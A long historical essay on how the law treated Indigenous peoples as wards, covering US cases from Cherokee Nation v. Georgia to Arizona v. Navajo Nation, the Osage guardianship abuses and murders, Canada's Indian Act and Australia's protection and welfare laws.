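In the late 1820s Georgia passed laws to abolish the Cherokee government and seize Cherokee land, which federal treaties had guaranteed. The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop the state. They could sue Georgia there only if they counted as a "foreign state" under the Constitution.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the Cherokee were a state and could manage their own affairs. But they lived within the borders of the United States, and their treaties placed them under its protection. He therefore called tribes "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He concluded that the Cherokee were not a foreign nation, so the Court could not hear their case.

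Marshall described a weak nation's dependence on a strong one, and he did not find that the Cherokee lacked ability. *Hidden Citizens* (Mccoy, 2016) misreads his opinion as establishing that Native Americans were unable to manage their own affairs.

The comparison also left out the main safeguard of ordinary guardianship, which is that a court that declares somebody a ward normally supervises the guardian afterwards. But Marshall told the Cherokee that even if they had suffered wrongs, "this is not the tribunal which can redress the past".

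In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land because only the federal government could deal with the tribe. The ruling protected the Cherokee only as long as the federal government was willing to protect them. In 1838 federal troops forced most of them to leave for what is now Oklahoma.

### A power drawn from weakness

In 1883 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not try a Sioux man, Crow Dog, for killing another Sioux on tribal land. The two men's families had already settled the matter by their own custom. Congress responded in 1885 by giving federal courts jurisdiction over murder and six other crimes between Native Americans on reservations. Two men accused of a killing on the Hoopa Valley reservation in California challenged the law.

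Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, so in *United States v. Kagama* (1886) Justice Samuel Miller had to identify one that allowed a federal law against murder on a reservation. The law's supporters cited the power to regulate commerce with the tribes, but Miller thought this "a very strained construction" because murder is not commerce. He based the power on the tribes' condition instead. They "are the wards of the nation", he wrote, and depended on the United States for food and for their political rights. He concluded that from their weakness "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power".

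Marshall had written that the relation "resembles" wardship, and Miller dropped the qualification. A private guardian also has power because of a duty to protect, but a court or statute confers that power and limits it. Miller derived federal power from the tribes' need alone, which sets no limit. He also conceded that their helplessness was "largely due" to the federal government's dealings with them. No honest judge would accept a man's poverty as a reason for making the person who emptied his bank account his guardian.

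Miller made the serious practical point that the people of the surrounding states were often the tribes' "deadliest enemies", and that only federal authority was likely to restrain them. But this was an argument for protecting tribes from their neighbours, while the 1885 law applied to what members of a tribe did to each other.

### Breaking a treaty in good faith

An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache provided that no sale of their common land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal negotiators collected signatures for an agreement to give up most of the reservation, and in 1900 Congress passed a law to carry it out. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, and others sued, saying that the negotiators had deceived the signers and had too few signatures, and that Congress had then changed the terms without asking the tribes again.

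Justice Edward White, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), declined to examine the tribes' allegations. He reasoned that Congress had full authority over its wards' property, and that a treaty could not limit that authority because an emergency might one day require a sale that the wards refused. Congress could therefore override a treaty with a tribe by passing a later law, as it could override a treaty with a foreign country. White wrote that the courts "must presume that Congress acted in perfect good faith", and he called the exchange of tribal land for money "a mere change in the form of investment". He said that if the law had injured the tribes, they should complain to Congress.

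A private guardian could have done almost none of this. Ruth's guardian could not sell her house without a judge's approval. If she said he had tricked her into signing the sale, the judge would not presume his good faith or tell her to take the complaint to him. Congress was also selling the tribes' land to its own voters. The Indian Claims Commission, a tribunal Congress created in 1946, awarded the three tribes about $2 million in compensation in 1955, when other people had owned the land for half a century.

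### Allotment

The agreement Lone Wolf fought was part of a wider policy of dividing reservations into private plots. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the head of a family typically received 160 acres. The government held the title in trust for 25 years, free of tax, while the recipient learned to live from the land. It then issued a "fee patent", a deed of full ownership, and the recipient ceased to be a ward, whereas wardship for tribes had never had an end date.

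Native Americans owned about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 50 million by 1934. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, tribes ceded or sold 60 million acres as "surplus" after every family had its plot. Individual owners lost most of the rest once their land was out of trust. Most of the loss therefore came from officials deciding how much land a family needed and treating the remainder as spare, which did not depend on anyone's competence.

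The individual losses depended heavily on findings of competence. Although such a finding would have been a victory for Ruth, it led many Native Americans to lose their land, because the fee patent that followed let the county tax the land and let creditors and dealers acquire it.

### Competent against their will

In 1906 the Burke Act allowed the Secretary of the Interior to end the trust early for anyone he considered competent. At first people had to apply, and in 1907 and 1908 the Indian Office, which ran the policy, approved nearly everyone. It then found that 60% of those with patents had already lost their land, according to *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025). Officials became stricter, but only for a few years.

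Franklin Lane, who became Secretary of the Interior in 1913, wanted to release competent Native Americans from federal care "irrespective of whether the Indians petition for such action or not". He sent out competency commissions, whose work is described in *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (McDonnell, 1981). The commissioners went through a list of a reservation's residents with the local superintendent, questioned people, and were supposed to visit their homes. They looked mainly for literacy and self-sufficiency. One commissioner, John Wise, usually spent 15 to 30 minutes on each case and did not require any education.

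Lane also designed a ceremony for handing over the patents. Each recipient came out of a tepee, shot an arrow to mark the end of Indian life, put both hands on a plough and received a purse as a reminder to save. On the morning of the first ceremony, at the Yankton reservation in South Dakota in May 1916, Lane discovered that many recipients had already agreed to sell their land. He withdrew 25 names and gave patents to about 200 others.

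Many people did not want to be declared competent. At the Kiowa agency, only 12 of the 500 people interviewed signed applications. Rush Roberts, president of the Pawnee Tribal Council, told a commission through an interpreter that he could not read, write or speak English and did not want a patent, but the commission gave him one anyway. Lane described those who resisted as "the very ones we should be sure to get", presumably because he thought that anyone shrewd enough to avoid the tax could manage a farm. An official at Crow Creek had argued in 1912 that asking for a patent was itself evidence of incompetence, since people could use trust land in the same way without paying tax.

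In 1917 Cato Sells, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, promised able-bodied adults of less than half Indian blood full control of their property. The policy relied on ancestry instead of assessing each person's competence. Sells said that a competent Indian would no longer be "half ward and half citizen", and that the policy would mean "reduced appropriations by the Government".

McMillen counts more than 32,000 patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, and estimates that officials issued about 10,000 of them without the owners' consent. The owner usually mortgaged the land to pay the new tax, fell behind on the mortgage, and lost the land to the lender or the county. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah described this in a 1928 statement signed with her thumbprint: "I didn't want to be turned loose by the Government." Local white buyers gained most, as they did from the courts' guardianships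 over the oil-rich Osage in Oklahoma. At the Otoe agency, the superintendent and his clerk worked with a land dealer to fill in people's applications for them.

Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe in Idaho, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their patents and would not pay the tax. In 1923 a federal appeal court agreed that freedom from tax during the trust period was a property right, which the government could not remove without consent. But the Indian Office treated anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land as having consented. That group included most of the people who had been ruined. McMillen writes that the remedy left the great majority with little recourse.

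Officials had reasons to release wards too early and reasons to keep them too long. Members of Congress suspected the Indian Office of keeping competent people as wards to preserve its own work, and pressed it to release them. The wards themselves had no reliable way to end their wardship when they wanted to, or to keep it when they needed protection. In 1934 Congress protected the remaining land by stopping allotment and extending the existing trusts, but the trusts no longer had an end date.

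### Porter v. Hall

In 1924 Congress granted citizenship to all Native Americans born in the United States. Charles Burke, Sells's successor, told his staff that citizenship did not end wardship and that the new citizens could vote on the same terms as other residents of their states. Arizona's constitution barred anyone "under guardianship, non compos mentis, or insane" from voting.

In August 1928 Peter Porter and Rudolph Johnson, two Pima men from the Gila River reservation, registered to vote as Democrats. Mattie Hall, the county recorder, rejected their registrations. *Restricted Citizenship* (Bassett, 2011) uses officials' letters to show that party politics played a large part in the dispute. The state's attorney general, John Murphy, had announced in 1924 that Native Americans could vote, but he worried that the Republicans, who then controlled the federal government, would influence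 them. In July 1928 another Democratic lawyer warned the governor that Republicans intended to register about 1,500 Navajo in a single county. Murphy later defended Hall in court.

The Arizona Supreme Court rejected Hall's argument that a reservation was not part of the state, but ruled two to one against Porter and Johnson on guardianship. Justice Lockwood reasoned that the three phrases in the constitution must all refer to people unable to manage their own affairs. He defined a person under guardianship as anyone whom the law considers unable to do so and places under an authority that can regulate them differently from ordinary citizens. Because federal judges had called all Indians wards since Marshall, and only Congress could release them, he concluded that the two men were under guardianship.

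Lockwood also argued that people exempt from a state's laws should not help make them. This is the better argument, since state criminal law generally did not apply to Native Americans on reservations. But it does not concern anyone's capacity, and Arizona's constitution contained no such rule.

Chief Justice Ross (1928) dissented briefly in *Porter v. Hall*. Marshall had written only that the tribes' position resembled wardship, and Ross thought the constitution referred only to guardianship that a court had imposed after a hearing. Neither Porter nor Johnson had ever had such a hearing. Earlier that year, the same court had allowed a Hopi man to sit on a jury, and the law required jurors to be intelligent and of sound mind.

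The ruling came four days before the election. According to Mccoy, a 1936 federal study found that seven states denied Native Americans the vote, but only Arizona did so on the ground of guardianship.

### Harrison v. Laveen

Thousands of Native Americans from Arizona served in the Second World War, including Frank Harrison. In 1947, he and Harry Austin, both Yavapai from the Fort McDowell reservation, tried to register to vote in Maricopa County. Roger Laveen, the county recorder, turned them away, and they sued.

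Levi Udall, who as a county attorney in 1924 had advised that Native Americans were entitled to vote, wrote the court's unanimous opinion in *Harrison v. Laveen* (Udall, 1948). He wrote that Marshall had used "ward" as an analogy and that later judges "began using" the word literally. In a real guardianship, he wrote, the guardian has custody of the ward, decides where the ward lives, can choose the ward's company and prevents the ward from making contracts about property. No federal official had such powers over Harrison or Austin, who could leave the reservation whenever they liked. A real ward would also have needed a guardian to bring the lawsuit. The United States had told the court that it did not regard the two men as persons under guardianship, and Udall observed that a state court could not make it a guardian against its will.

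Udall's comparison would have been less convincing fifty years earlier, when federal agents controlled much more of daily life on reservations. Until 1934, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs could decide who visited a reservation. But Lockwood's reading was flawed regardless of the date, because it treated every Native American on a reservation as incapable. Udall pointed out that many were as able to handle their affairs as their white neighbours.

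The court overruled *Porter*. Arizona had more than 24,000 Native American adults, but the state still required voters to read the Constitution in English, and many older people could not. Congress suspended literacy tests throughout the country in 1970. Udall's decision did not help someone in Ruth's position, because the ban on voters under guardianship stayed in Arizona's constitution with its original wording until 2000, according to the State Bar of Arizona.

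### Canada's definition of "person"

Canada wrote wardship into a statute. The Indian Act of 1876 defined "person" as "an individual other than an Indian", unless the context clearly required something else. The definition applied within the Act, where it mostly distinguished outsiders from the people whom the Act governed. An Indian could still own goods, for example, or stand trial for theft, so people overstate the definition's meaning when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as proof that Canadian law did not regard Indians as human beings. In the United States, by contrast, a federal judge in Nebraska ruled in 1879 that the Ponca chief Standing Bear was a "person" who could challenge his detention by the army.

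The rest of the Act did more harm than the definition. It gave federal officials control over reserve land and band money. A man could leave this wardship through "enfranchisement", usually by satisfying an official of his good character and completing three years' probation, but he then lost his legal status as an Indian. Under the original Act, an Indian who became a doctor, lawyer or clergyman lost that status automatically. Because the law no longer counted these professionals as Indians, their success did not change the government's view of those who kept the status.

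In 1927 Canada also made it an offence to raise money for an Indian land claim without official permission. As guardian, the government could thus prevent its wards from paying a lawyer to sue it. Parliament repealed this rule and the definition of "person" in 1951, and in 1960 it let Indians vote in federal elections without giving up their status.

### Suing the guardian

American tribes have used the language of wardship to enforce the government's duties as guardian. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that the government's handling of tribal money must meet "the most exacting fiduciary standards". Before 1946 a tribe generally needed a special act of Congress to sue the government for money. That year Congress set up the Indian Claims Commission for existing claims and let tribes bring later ones in the ordinary claims court. In 1980 the Supreme Court declined to follow White in presuming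 Congress's good faith, and upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

The largest case came out of allotment. The government leased out the plots it still held in trust and paid the rent and royalties into accounts for the owners. As owners died, their heirs inherited shares of each plot, until some plots had hundreds of owners who each received a few cents. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker from Montana, sued on behalf of the account holders and asked the government to show what it had done with their money. The government could not, because it had lost or destroyed many of the records. A judge found it in breach of its duty in 1999 and held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce documents.

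The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the settlement the next year. About $1.5 billion went to account holders, many of whom received less than $2,000. Most of the rest went to buying small shares of land and returning them to tribes. The account holders had claimed as much as $47 billion, while a judge in 2008 had put the figure at $456 million. Nobody could say which was closer, because the government, as guardian, had not kept the records needed to prove how much it owed.

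In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court interpreted the government's duty to tribes narrowly. About a third of homes on the Navajo reservation have no running water. The Navajo argued that their 1868 treaty obliged the government to assess how much water they needed and plan how to supply it. The justices agreed that the treaty had reserved water for the reservation, but ruled five to four that the government need not take active steps to secure it. A private trustee has many duties that no document spells out, but the majority held that the United States has only those it has accepted in a treaty, statute or regulation.

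In 1886, Miller derived Congress's power over the tribes from their dependence alone, without relying on any such text. If dependence is enough to create the power, it should arguably also create at least some of the duty.

The federal government has kept its power as guardian. In the 1950s Congress "terminated" its relationship with more than a hundred tribes and bands, ending federal protection of their land, and some lost most of it. Congress restored the relationship with the Menominee of Wisconsin in 1973, after years of campaigning. Tribes now have their own governments and run many services that federal officials once controlled, but the United States still holds some 56 million acres in trust, and owners generally need federal approval to sell that land.

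Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting in the Navajo case, thought the tribe's request to learn what water rights the government held for it was modest. In 1961, the Navajo had tried to join an earlier lawsuit over the Colorado River so they could represent themselves. The government, which was already representing them in that case, opposed the move, and the Supreme Court turned them down.

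## The Osage guardianships in Oklahoma

Other tribes lost much of their land through allotment, but the Osage of Oklahoma kept common ownership of the most valuable part of their reservation, the oil beneath it. By the early 1920s they were, per person, among the richest people in the world. Many were also wards, and their guardians took millions of dollars of their income without needing to take title to the oil.

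### Headrights

In 1870 the Osage sold their land in Kansas for $1.25 an acre and used part of the proceeds to buy a reservation, 1.47 million acres of hilly, rocky country in what became Oklahoma. The government later pressed them to divide the reservation into private plots. Their elected council refused, and the Indian Office abolished it in 1900, according to Webb-Storey's *Culture Clash* (1998), a doctoral thesis on three Osage families, one of them her own.

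Allotment followed, but on better terms than other tribes had received. The Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* records that Chief James Bigheart insisted on keeping the minerals in common ownership. In 1906 the U.S. Congress divided the surface land among the 2,229 people on the tribal roll, including infants, giving each about 657 acres. The tribe kept the oil and gas, and each enrolled person had an equal share of the income, which became known as a headright. Owners could leave a headright to their heirs but could not sell it. Osages born from July 1907 onwards could get a headright only by inheriting one.

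The Chemawa American's *Facts About Oklahoma Indians* (1920) reported that each Osage had received more than $7,000 in the previous year. Oil companies paid the tribe a sixth of the value of the oil they pumped and bid against each other for leases. Three lease auctions in fiscal year 1922 raised about $22 million, according to the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, or nearly $10,000 for every headright. Between 1921 and 1925 a headright brought in $8,600 to $13,400 a year, and a person who had inherited from relatives might own several.

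### Restricted by ancestry, incompetent by court order

Federal officials decided which Osages could control their own land and income. Under the 1906 act, the Secretary of the Interior could give a certificate of competency to any adult who applied and proved able to manage their own affairs, which in practice meant reading, writing and speaking English well enough to do business. An Osage without a certificate was "restricted". In 1921 Congress lifted the restrictions on the land of every adult with less than half Indian ancestry, without assessing anyone's competence, and made the Secretary's ruling on a person's ancestry final. Those with half or more stayed restricted unless they had a certificate, however capable they were.

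County judges decided who had a guardian. A 1912 act, reprinted in Rarick's *Lands Allotted Among the Osage Indians* (1978), gave Oklahoma's county courts authority over the property of orphaned minors and of adults whom state law considered incompetent. Judges appointed guardians freely, and by the end of 1924 there were about 600, mostly local lawyers and businessmen. Many restricted Osages still had no guardian. The text of the 1921 act does not require one for every Osage of half or more Indian ancestry, although Osage Culture, an Osage website, says it does.

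The journalist Dennis McAuliffe argued that the tribe's attorney, A. T. Woodward, chose a guardian for each ward and that the judges merely approved his choices. Woodward was guardian to four Osages, all of whom died before 1923. McAuliffe was not neutral, since he suspected Woodward of killing McAuliffe's Osage grandmother. But Woodward had a clear conflict of interest as both the tribe's attorney and a guardian of individual Osages.

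### Who received the surplus

Writers disagree about what happened to a restricted person's income above $1,000 a quarter. The anthropologist Garrick Bailey wrote that federal officials held and invested it, while McAuliffe wrote that guardians kept it. Webb-Storey reports both accounts without reconciling them.

A March 1921 act of Congress largely explains the difference. An adult without a certificate received $1,000 a quarter, and the Secretary invested the rest in public bonds or Oklahoma bank deposits. If the adult had a guardian, the guardian received the income without the $1,000 limit. Bailey's account therefore fits restricted people without guardians, and McAuliffe's is closer for those who had one. Guardians still had to hold the money for the ward and account for it to the county court.

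Local people had a reason to have an Osage declared incompetent, because the finding moved the surplus from a federal account to a guardian in the county. In May 1921, two months after the act passed, a court found Adair Hickey incompetent. His guardian, John Bird, received all of Hickey's quarterly payments until September 1924, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Hickey v. United States* (1933).

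The federal superintendent of the Osage tried to apply the $1,000 limit to guardians as well. He chose to oppose a sympathetic ward, Mary Pryor, who was over eighty and had property worth more than $100,000, an income of more than $10,000 a year, and one son, who was as rich as she was. Her guardian had spent $4,886 on her in seven months, and the superintendent conceded that the guardian was honest. In *Wright v. Lamb* (1924), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that the limit bound only the Secretary. The judges saw no point in saving Pryor's money so that she could have "a more gorgeous casket".

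They were right about Mary Pryor, because the limit would have saved an old woman's money for an heir who didn't need it instead of letting her enjoy it. But the same ruling left dishonest guardians answerable only to the county courts. The U.S. Supreme Court had just reached a similar result, holding that once the Secretary had paid money to a guardian, he could not control how the guardian used or invested it.

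### Martha Roberts's income

In November 1923 the Indian Rights Association, a reform group in Philadelphia, sent investigators to Oklahoma. One was Zitkala-Sa, a Yankton Sioux writer also known as Gertrude Bonnin. She wanted to see a guardianship hearing, so she picked a case from the court calendars without knowing the people or the dispute.

The ward was Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. She wanted to live with her parents in another county and move her case there. Her guardian, L. T. Hill, kept a store in Hominy and made her shop there. She said he had charged her full price for faded blankets with holes in them. The figures below, from Zitkala-Sa's account, do not all cover the same months, but they give a rough picture of one year.

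| Martha Roberts's money, about 1923 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income from her headrights | at least $15,000 |
| Her allowance, at $75 a week | $3,900 |
| Gasoline bill for eight months | $2,750 |
| Court's award to her guardian | $1,900 |
| Wages of a man to look after livestock she did not want, at $50 a month | $600 |

These three charges came to more than Roberts's full allowance, and even if she had received all of it, nearly $6,000 of her income would still be unexplained. Hill instead told her she had no money and gave her $1.50 or $2.50 at a time, which he called a loan. Hill's father-in-law sold gasoline. At 25 cents a gallon, roughly the price at the time, $2,750 would have bought 11,000 gallons, enough to drive her Packard about 450 miles a day.

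When Roberts moved to her parents' county anyway, Hill took the car and her furniture, including the stove, and published a newspaper notice warning people not to give her credit. When her baby fell ill, the only doctor she could find left after hearing of the notice, and Hill refused to send money. After the baby died, Hill offered to arrange the funeral.

Judge Sturgill, who had appointed Hill and approved the gasoline bill, had since left the bench and now appeared as Hill's lawyer. Local people said that the new judge owed Sturgill his job. Sturgill told the court that Roberts was crazy, and the new judge dismissed her case within half an hour. Zitkala-Sa then visited Roberts and talked with her for hours, as the judge could have done, and found her sane and very intelligent, though she could not read. Zitkala-Sa heard only the family's version of what happened outside court, but she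 saw the hearing herself.

Other Osage wards lost money in similar ways. Webb-Storey describes guardians who sold their wards goods at three or four times the normal price, lent them money at extortionate interest or took kickbacks from car dealers. Guardians also charged an average of about $1,200 a year for managing a ward's affairs, roughly what an American factory worker earned.

### "Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians"

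Zitkala-Sa wrote up her findings with the lawyer Charles Fabens and Matthew Sniffen of the Indian Rights Association in *Oklahoma's poor rich Indians* (1924). Most of the Association's report concerns other tribes in the state, the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Creek and Seminole, whose members owned oil individually. The worst cases among them were at least as bad as Roberts's. Ledcie Stechi, a Choctaw child, owned oil land but lived in a shack with her grandmother on $15 a month of store credit. Her guardian, who owned a bank, tried to sell ten acres of the land, appraised at $90,000, for $2,000. When she was brought to town in 1923, she was starving and had malaria. She recovered at a school, but the guardian demanded her back, and she died in August. A court then appointed a guardian for the grandmother, who was her heir, despite the old woman's protests.

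The report led to five weeks of congressional hearings, which fill 500 pages in the House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924). The Interior Department also sued 25 guardians of Osages that year. All of them settled out of court to avoid criminal prosecution.

A government study estimated that the 600 or so guardians had made $8 million of surplus income disappear by December 1924. That is about $13,000 per guardian, roughly one year's income from a headright. Much of the money was probably stolen, but later writers often say all of it was. A guardian could legally spend more than $1,000 a quarter on a ward, as Mary Pryor's guardian did, and it isn't clear how far the estimate allows for this.

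### Murder for an inheritance

A guardian could drain a ward's income but could not buy the headright, which could only be inherited. The 1906 act left inheritance to ordinary Oklahoma law, except that when someone died without a spouse or children, the parents inherited equally. Heirs did not have to be Native American. A white man who married an Osage woman could therefore inherit from her, including whatever she had inherited from relatives who died before her.

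Between 1918 and 1923 Mollie Burkhart lost her mother, three sisters, a brother-in-law and a cousin. Some were shot, a bomb destroyed one sister's house, and others may have been poisoned. Much of the family's oil wealth passed to Mollie, whose husband, Ernest Burkhart, was white. His uncle William Hale, a rich cattleman who posed as a friend of the Osage, had organised the killings with Ernest's help. Mollie was diabetic, and there is evidence that Ernest was poisoning her insulin.

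English law once barred a lunatic's heir from having custody of him, for fear of this kind of crime. Oklahoma's courts took no such precaution. A register in the National Archives' *Records Pertaining to the Osage Indian Murders* lists Burkhart as guardian of his and Mollie's two children.

The tribal council asked the federal government for help, and the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, sent undercover agents. Courts convicted five men of killing three Osages and two white people. Hale and Burkhart received life sentences but were later paroled.

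The number of murders is uncertain. *Osage Indian Murder Cases* (1953), by the FBI, reports two dozen suspicious deaths before the FBI's investigation began. The American Bar Association reports that some evidence points to hundreds over fifteen years or more. Local doctors, coroners and police were often corrupt, so they sometimes had reasons to hide murders they should have identified.

In *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), the book that made the case famous, David Grann compared a government list of guardians with the deaths of their wards. One guardian had lost eight of his eleven wards, and another had lost more than half of thirteen. Some of the wards were probably old or ill, and the list doesn't show how they died, but Grann thought the rates were far too high to be natural. Bailey, writing in 1970, blamed most Osage murders on migrant cowboys and oil workers who robbed people carrying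 large sums of cash. That may explain some of the shootings, but not what happened to Mollie Burkhart's family. Bailey's explanation also covers only known murders, and a poisoning might never have been counted as one.

### Why ownership and the courts did not protect them

Under common ownership, buyers could not acquire the oil from individual Osages as they acquired allotments elsewhere. But common ownership did not help a ward collect her share of the income, because her guardian had the legal power to do that for her. The ban on selling headrights also had the terrible side effect of leaving inheritance as the way for an outsider to get one.

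The county courts failed partly because much of the local economy depended on the guardians. The Indian Rights Association's investigators wrote that banks wanted a guardian's deposits, merchants wanted the ward's business, and friends wanted loans. The judge wanted the votes of these same people, who would have lost money if he had been strict with guardians.

Guardians owed their wards a fiduciary duty, but complaints went to the court that had appointed the guardian, as they later did in April Parks's case. The guardian also controlled the money a ward would need to hire a lawyer. Under the 1912 act, the federal superintendent could investigate waste and take a guardian to the county court, but he could not overrule the judge.

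A strong Osage government might have protected its members, but federal officials had abolished one council, and the 1906 act let the Secretary remove members of its successor for any cause he considered good. The Osage scholar Jean Dennison called the result a "void of justice" in Marketplace's *How government-mandated “guardianship” enabled the Osage murders*. The federal government claimed power over the Osage on the grounds that they needed protection, but when the Osage asked it to investigate the murders, they had to pay $20,000 towards the cost.

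### The 1925 act and its limits

In February 1925 the U.S. Congress took away much of the guardians' power. It ordered them to account for their wards' money within thirty days and return whatever they had received above $4,000 a year for an adult or $2,000 for a minor. One guardian, Bird, returned the excess. Guardians now needed approval from both the court and the superintendent of the Osage Agency to spend a ward's income, and no court could appoint a guardian for a restricted Osage without the consent of the Secretary of the Interior.

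The 1925 act allowed only heirs of Indian ancestry to inherit restricted land, money or headrights from an Osage of half or more Indian ancestry. The heirs did not have to be Osage, and Rarick reports that people later used "Mexican Indians" to get round the rule until Congress tightened it in 1950. The act exempted existing marriages, so a white husband who had already married for a headright could still inherit it. It barred convicted killers from inheriting, but did not stop killers who were never prosecuted.

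The reform moved control to federal officials rather than to the Osage. Adair Hickey's son Frank turned 21 in 1931, no longer needed a guardian, and asked for the inheritance that his guardian still held. The Tenth Circuit sent the money to the Osage Agency, the local federal office, instead of to Frank, because it had originally come from funds under the control of the Secretary of the Interior.

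Officials could now release a restricted person's surplus for medical bills, and the bills rose sharply. About a thousand restricted Osages paid more than $2.3 million to doctors and hospitals between 1926 and 1930, and nobody reviewed the charges. Some Osages arranged false bills with doctors and merchants in return for cash, because they had no other way to reach their own savings. Bailey also recorded that some Osages believed agency staff had taken more from them than all the guardians and merchants combined. Nobody investigated the staff, so it is impossible to say whether this was true.

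In 2011 the United States paid the Osage $380 million to settle a lawsuit over its management of their oil royalties and trust funds. That was about $170,000 for each original headright, before legal costs. The settlement did not compensate the Osage for what the county guardians had taken.

Most of the headrights that passed out of Osage hands have not returned. About 26% now belong to non-Osage people and institutions, some of whom inherited or received them innocently. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Non-Osage Headright Holders* (2022) lists the University of Texas, the Archbishop of New York and an animal charity in Tulsa. Some institutions want to give theirs back, but according to Osage Culture, federal law required them to sell instead, under rules about who could buy first. In 2021 the Osage Minerals Council voted to ask Congress to change the law.

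In September 2026 the Osage Nation's *HPP History/Production Information* listed a shareholder payment of $6,230. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *25 CFR Part 117* still caps the regular quarterly payment for adults without a certificate of competency at $1,000, the amount Congress set in 1921.

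## Aboriginal Australians under protectors and welfare boards

Australian governments put Aboriginal people under the guardianship of government officials by statute. Usually no judge was involved, whereas a county judge had to find an adult Osage incompetent, however carelessly, before that person got a guardian. For much of the twentieth century, the Australian officials could decide where most Aboriginal people lived, whom they worked for and who brought up their children.

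### The protection acts

Queensland passed its protection act in 1897, Western Australia in 1905, New South Wales in 1909 and the Northern Territory in 1910. By 1911 only Tasmania had no such law, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *National Overview*, a chapter of its 1997 report on children removed from their families. Aboriginal people needed protection because colonists had driven them off their land, and many were hungry, ill or in danger from settlers. But governments also expected them to die out and wanted them kept apart until then.

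Each act put a Chief Protector or a board in charge, and local police officers usually served as protectors. These officials controlled who entered and left the reserves, and who could marry or take a job. In Western Australia and the Northern Territory, the Chief Protector was also the legal guardian of Aboriginal children, even those whose parents were alive and looking after them. New South Wales at first required a court to find a child neglected before its board could take custody, but dropped that requirement in 1915.

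Whether somebody came under these laws depended on ancestry. Governments changed these rules to suit their policies, not because anyone's ability to manage their own affairs had changed. One researcher found more than 67 definitions of Aboriginality in over 700 pieces of legislation. Victoria and New South Wales used new definitions to push people of mixed descent off the reserves, and they lost their rations as a result.

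The guardians spent very little on their wards. In 1938–39 the federal government, which ran the Northern Territory, spent about £1 on each Aboriginal person there, while a non-Indigenous pensioner received £42 10s.

### Fred Waters

In February 1951 Aboriginal people in Darwin held a protest strike. The Territory's Director of Native Affairs, formerly called the Chief Protector, ordered one of the strike's leaders, Fred Waters, into custody and sent him to Haast Bluff, a desert reserve more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Director was Waters's legal guardian and said the removal was in Waters's own interests.

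A trade union helped Waters sue. In *Waters v. The Commonwealth* (1951), Justice Fullagar of the High Court of Australia held that he had no jurisdiction but gave his opinion of the case anyway. He called the Director's powers "vast" and accepted that the people under them were often "weak and helpless". But he wrote that when the Director acts, "every presumption has to be made in his favour", much as the U.S. Supreme Court had presumed the good faith of Congress in *Lone Wolf*. He thought the Director could consider the general interests of the community as well as Waters's welfare. On that reading, a guardian may confine a ward for the convenience of others, including employers the ward has gone on strike against.

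The union had damaged its own case with false evidence. The Director could not remove anyone who was lawfully employed, so the union's president swore that he had been present when the union hired Waters as a caretaker. He had been in another city at the time, and Fullagar concluded that the job was invented.

### A law that did not mention race

Paul Hasluck became the federal minister responsible for the Territory that year. He thought Australia's treatment of Aboriginal people made a mockery of its support for human rights abroad, and he wanted a law based on a person's need for care instead of race. He also expected that Aboriginal people would eventually live like other Australians, which was the aim of the policy known as assimilation. His main instrument was the Welfare Ordinance, which the Territory's legislature passed in 1953 and took effect on 13 May 1957.

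The Northern Territory's *Welfare Ordinance 1953-1960* (1960) let the Administrator, who headed the Territory's government, declare people wards if they needed special care. He had to judge this need by their manner of living, their inability to manage their affairs without help, their social habits and their "personal associations", which meant that their relatives could count against them.

The ordinance exempted anyone entitled to vote in the Territory, some immigrants, and people married to someone in either group. Aboriginal people in the Territory could not vote unless they had served in the armed forces, so the exemption covered almost everyone who was not Aboriginal. A white man who drank all day and slept in the street could become a ward only if he asked to. Officials generally did not make wards of people of mixed descent either, because they assumed these people were already assimilated.

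The Director of Welfare became the guardian of every ward "as if that ward were an infant". He could send a ward to a reserve or institution and keep them there if he thought it was in the ward's best interests. A ward who refused to go, or who left without permission, faced a £10 fine or three months in prison. The Director held nearly all the ward's property in trust, though the ward could sell goods worth up to £10 without him. He could sell or mortgage that property without the court approval that Ruth's guardian needed for a sale.

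The ordinance also required him to promote wards' education, health, housing and employment, keep accounts, and return their property with its income when the wardship ended. A ward could sue him without his permission, but he held the money the ward would have needed to pay a lawyer.

### The stud book

Because the law was supposed to apply to individuals, the government had to name each ward before the law could take effect. This took more than four years. Patrol officers drove around the Territory recording names, birth dates and languages. *Creating a legal identity* (Douglas and Chesterman, 2008) describes this work from the officers' reports and recollections. The resulting Register of Wards held 15,711 names, and its critics called it the "stud book". It left out the "nomads" whom officers had not yet found and six Aboriginal people known to the government. Officials added about 3,000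 more names roughly eighteen months later.

The register was full of mistakes. It listed one man as "Mipellakruk". Jack Doolan, a patrol officer, took this to be the man's answer, "me feller crook", meaning that he was ill. Another man appeared as Chisel because somebody had misheard Cecil. A man named Dick Lim escaped conviction for drinking because he was registered as Dick Lum. *'The Stud Book'*, a page on an Indigenous rights history site, gives the entries "Ruby Yaws" and "One-armed Bob".

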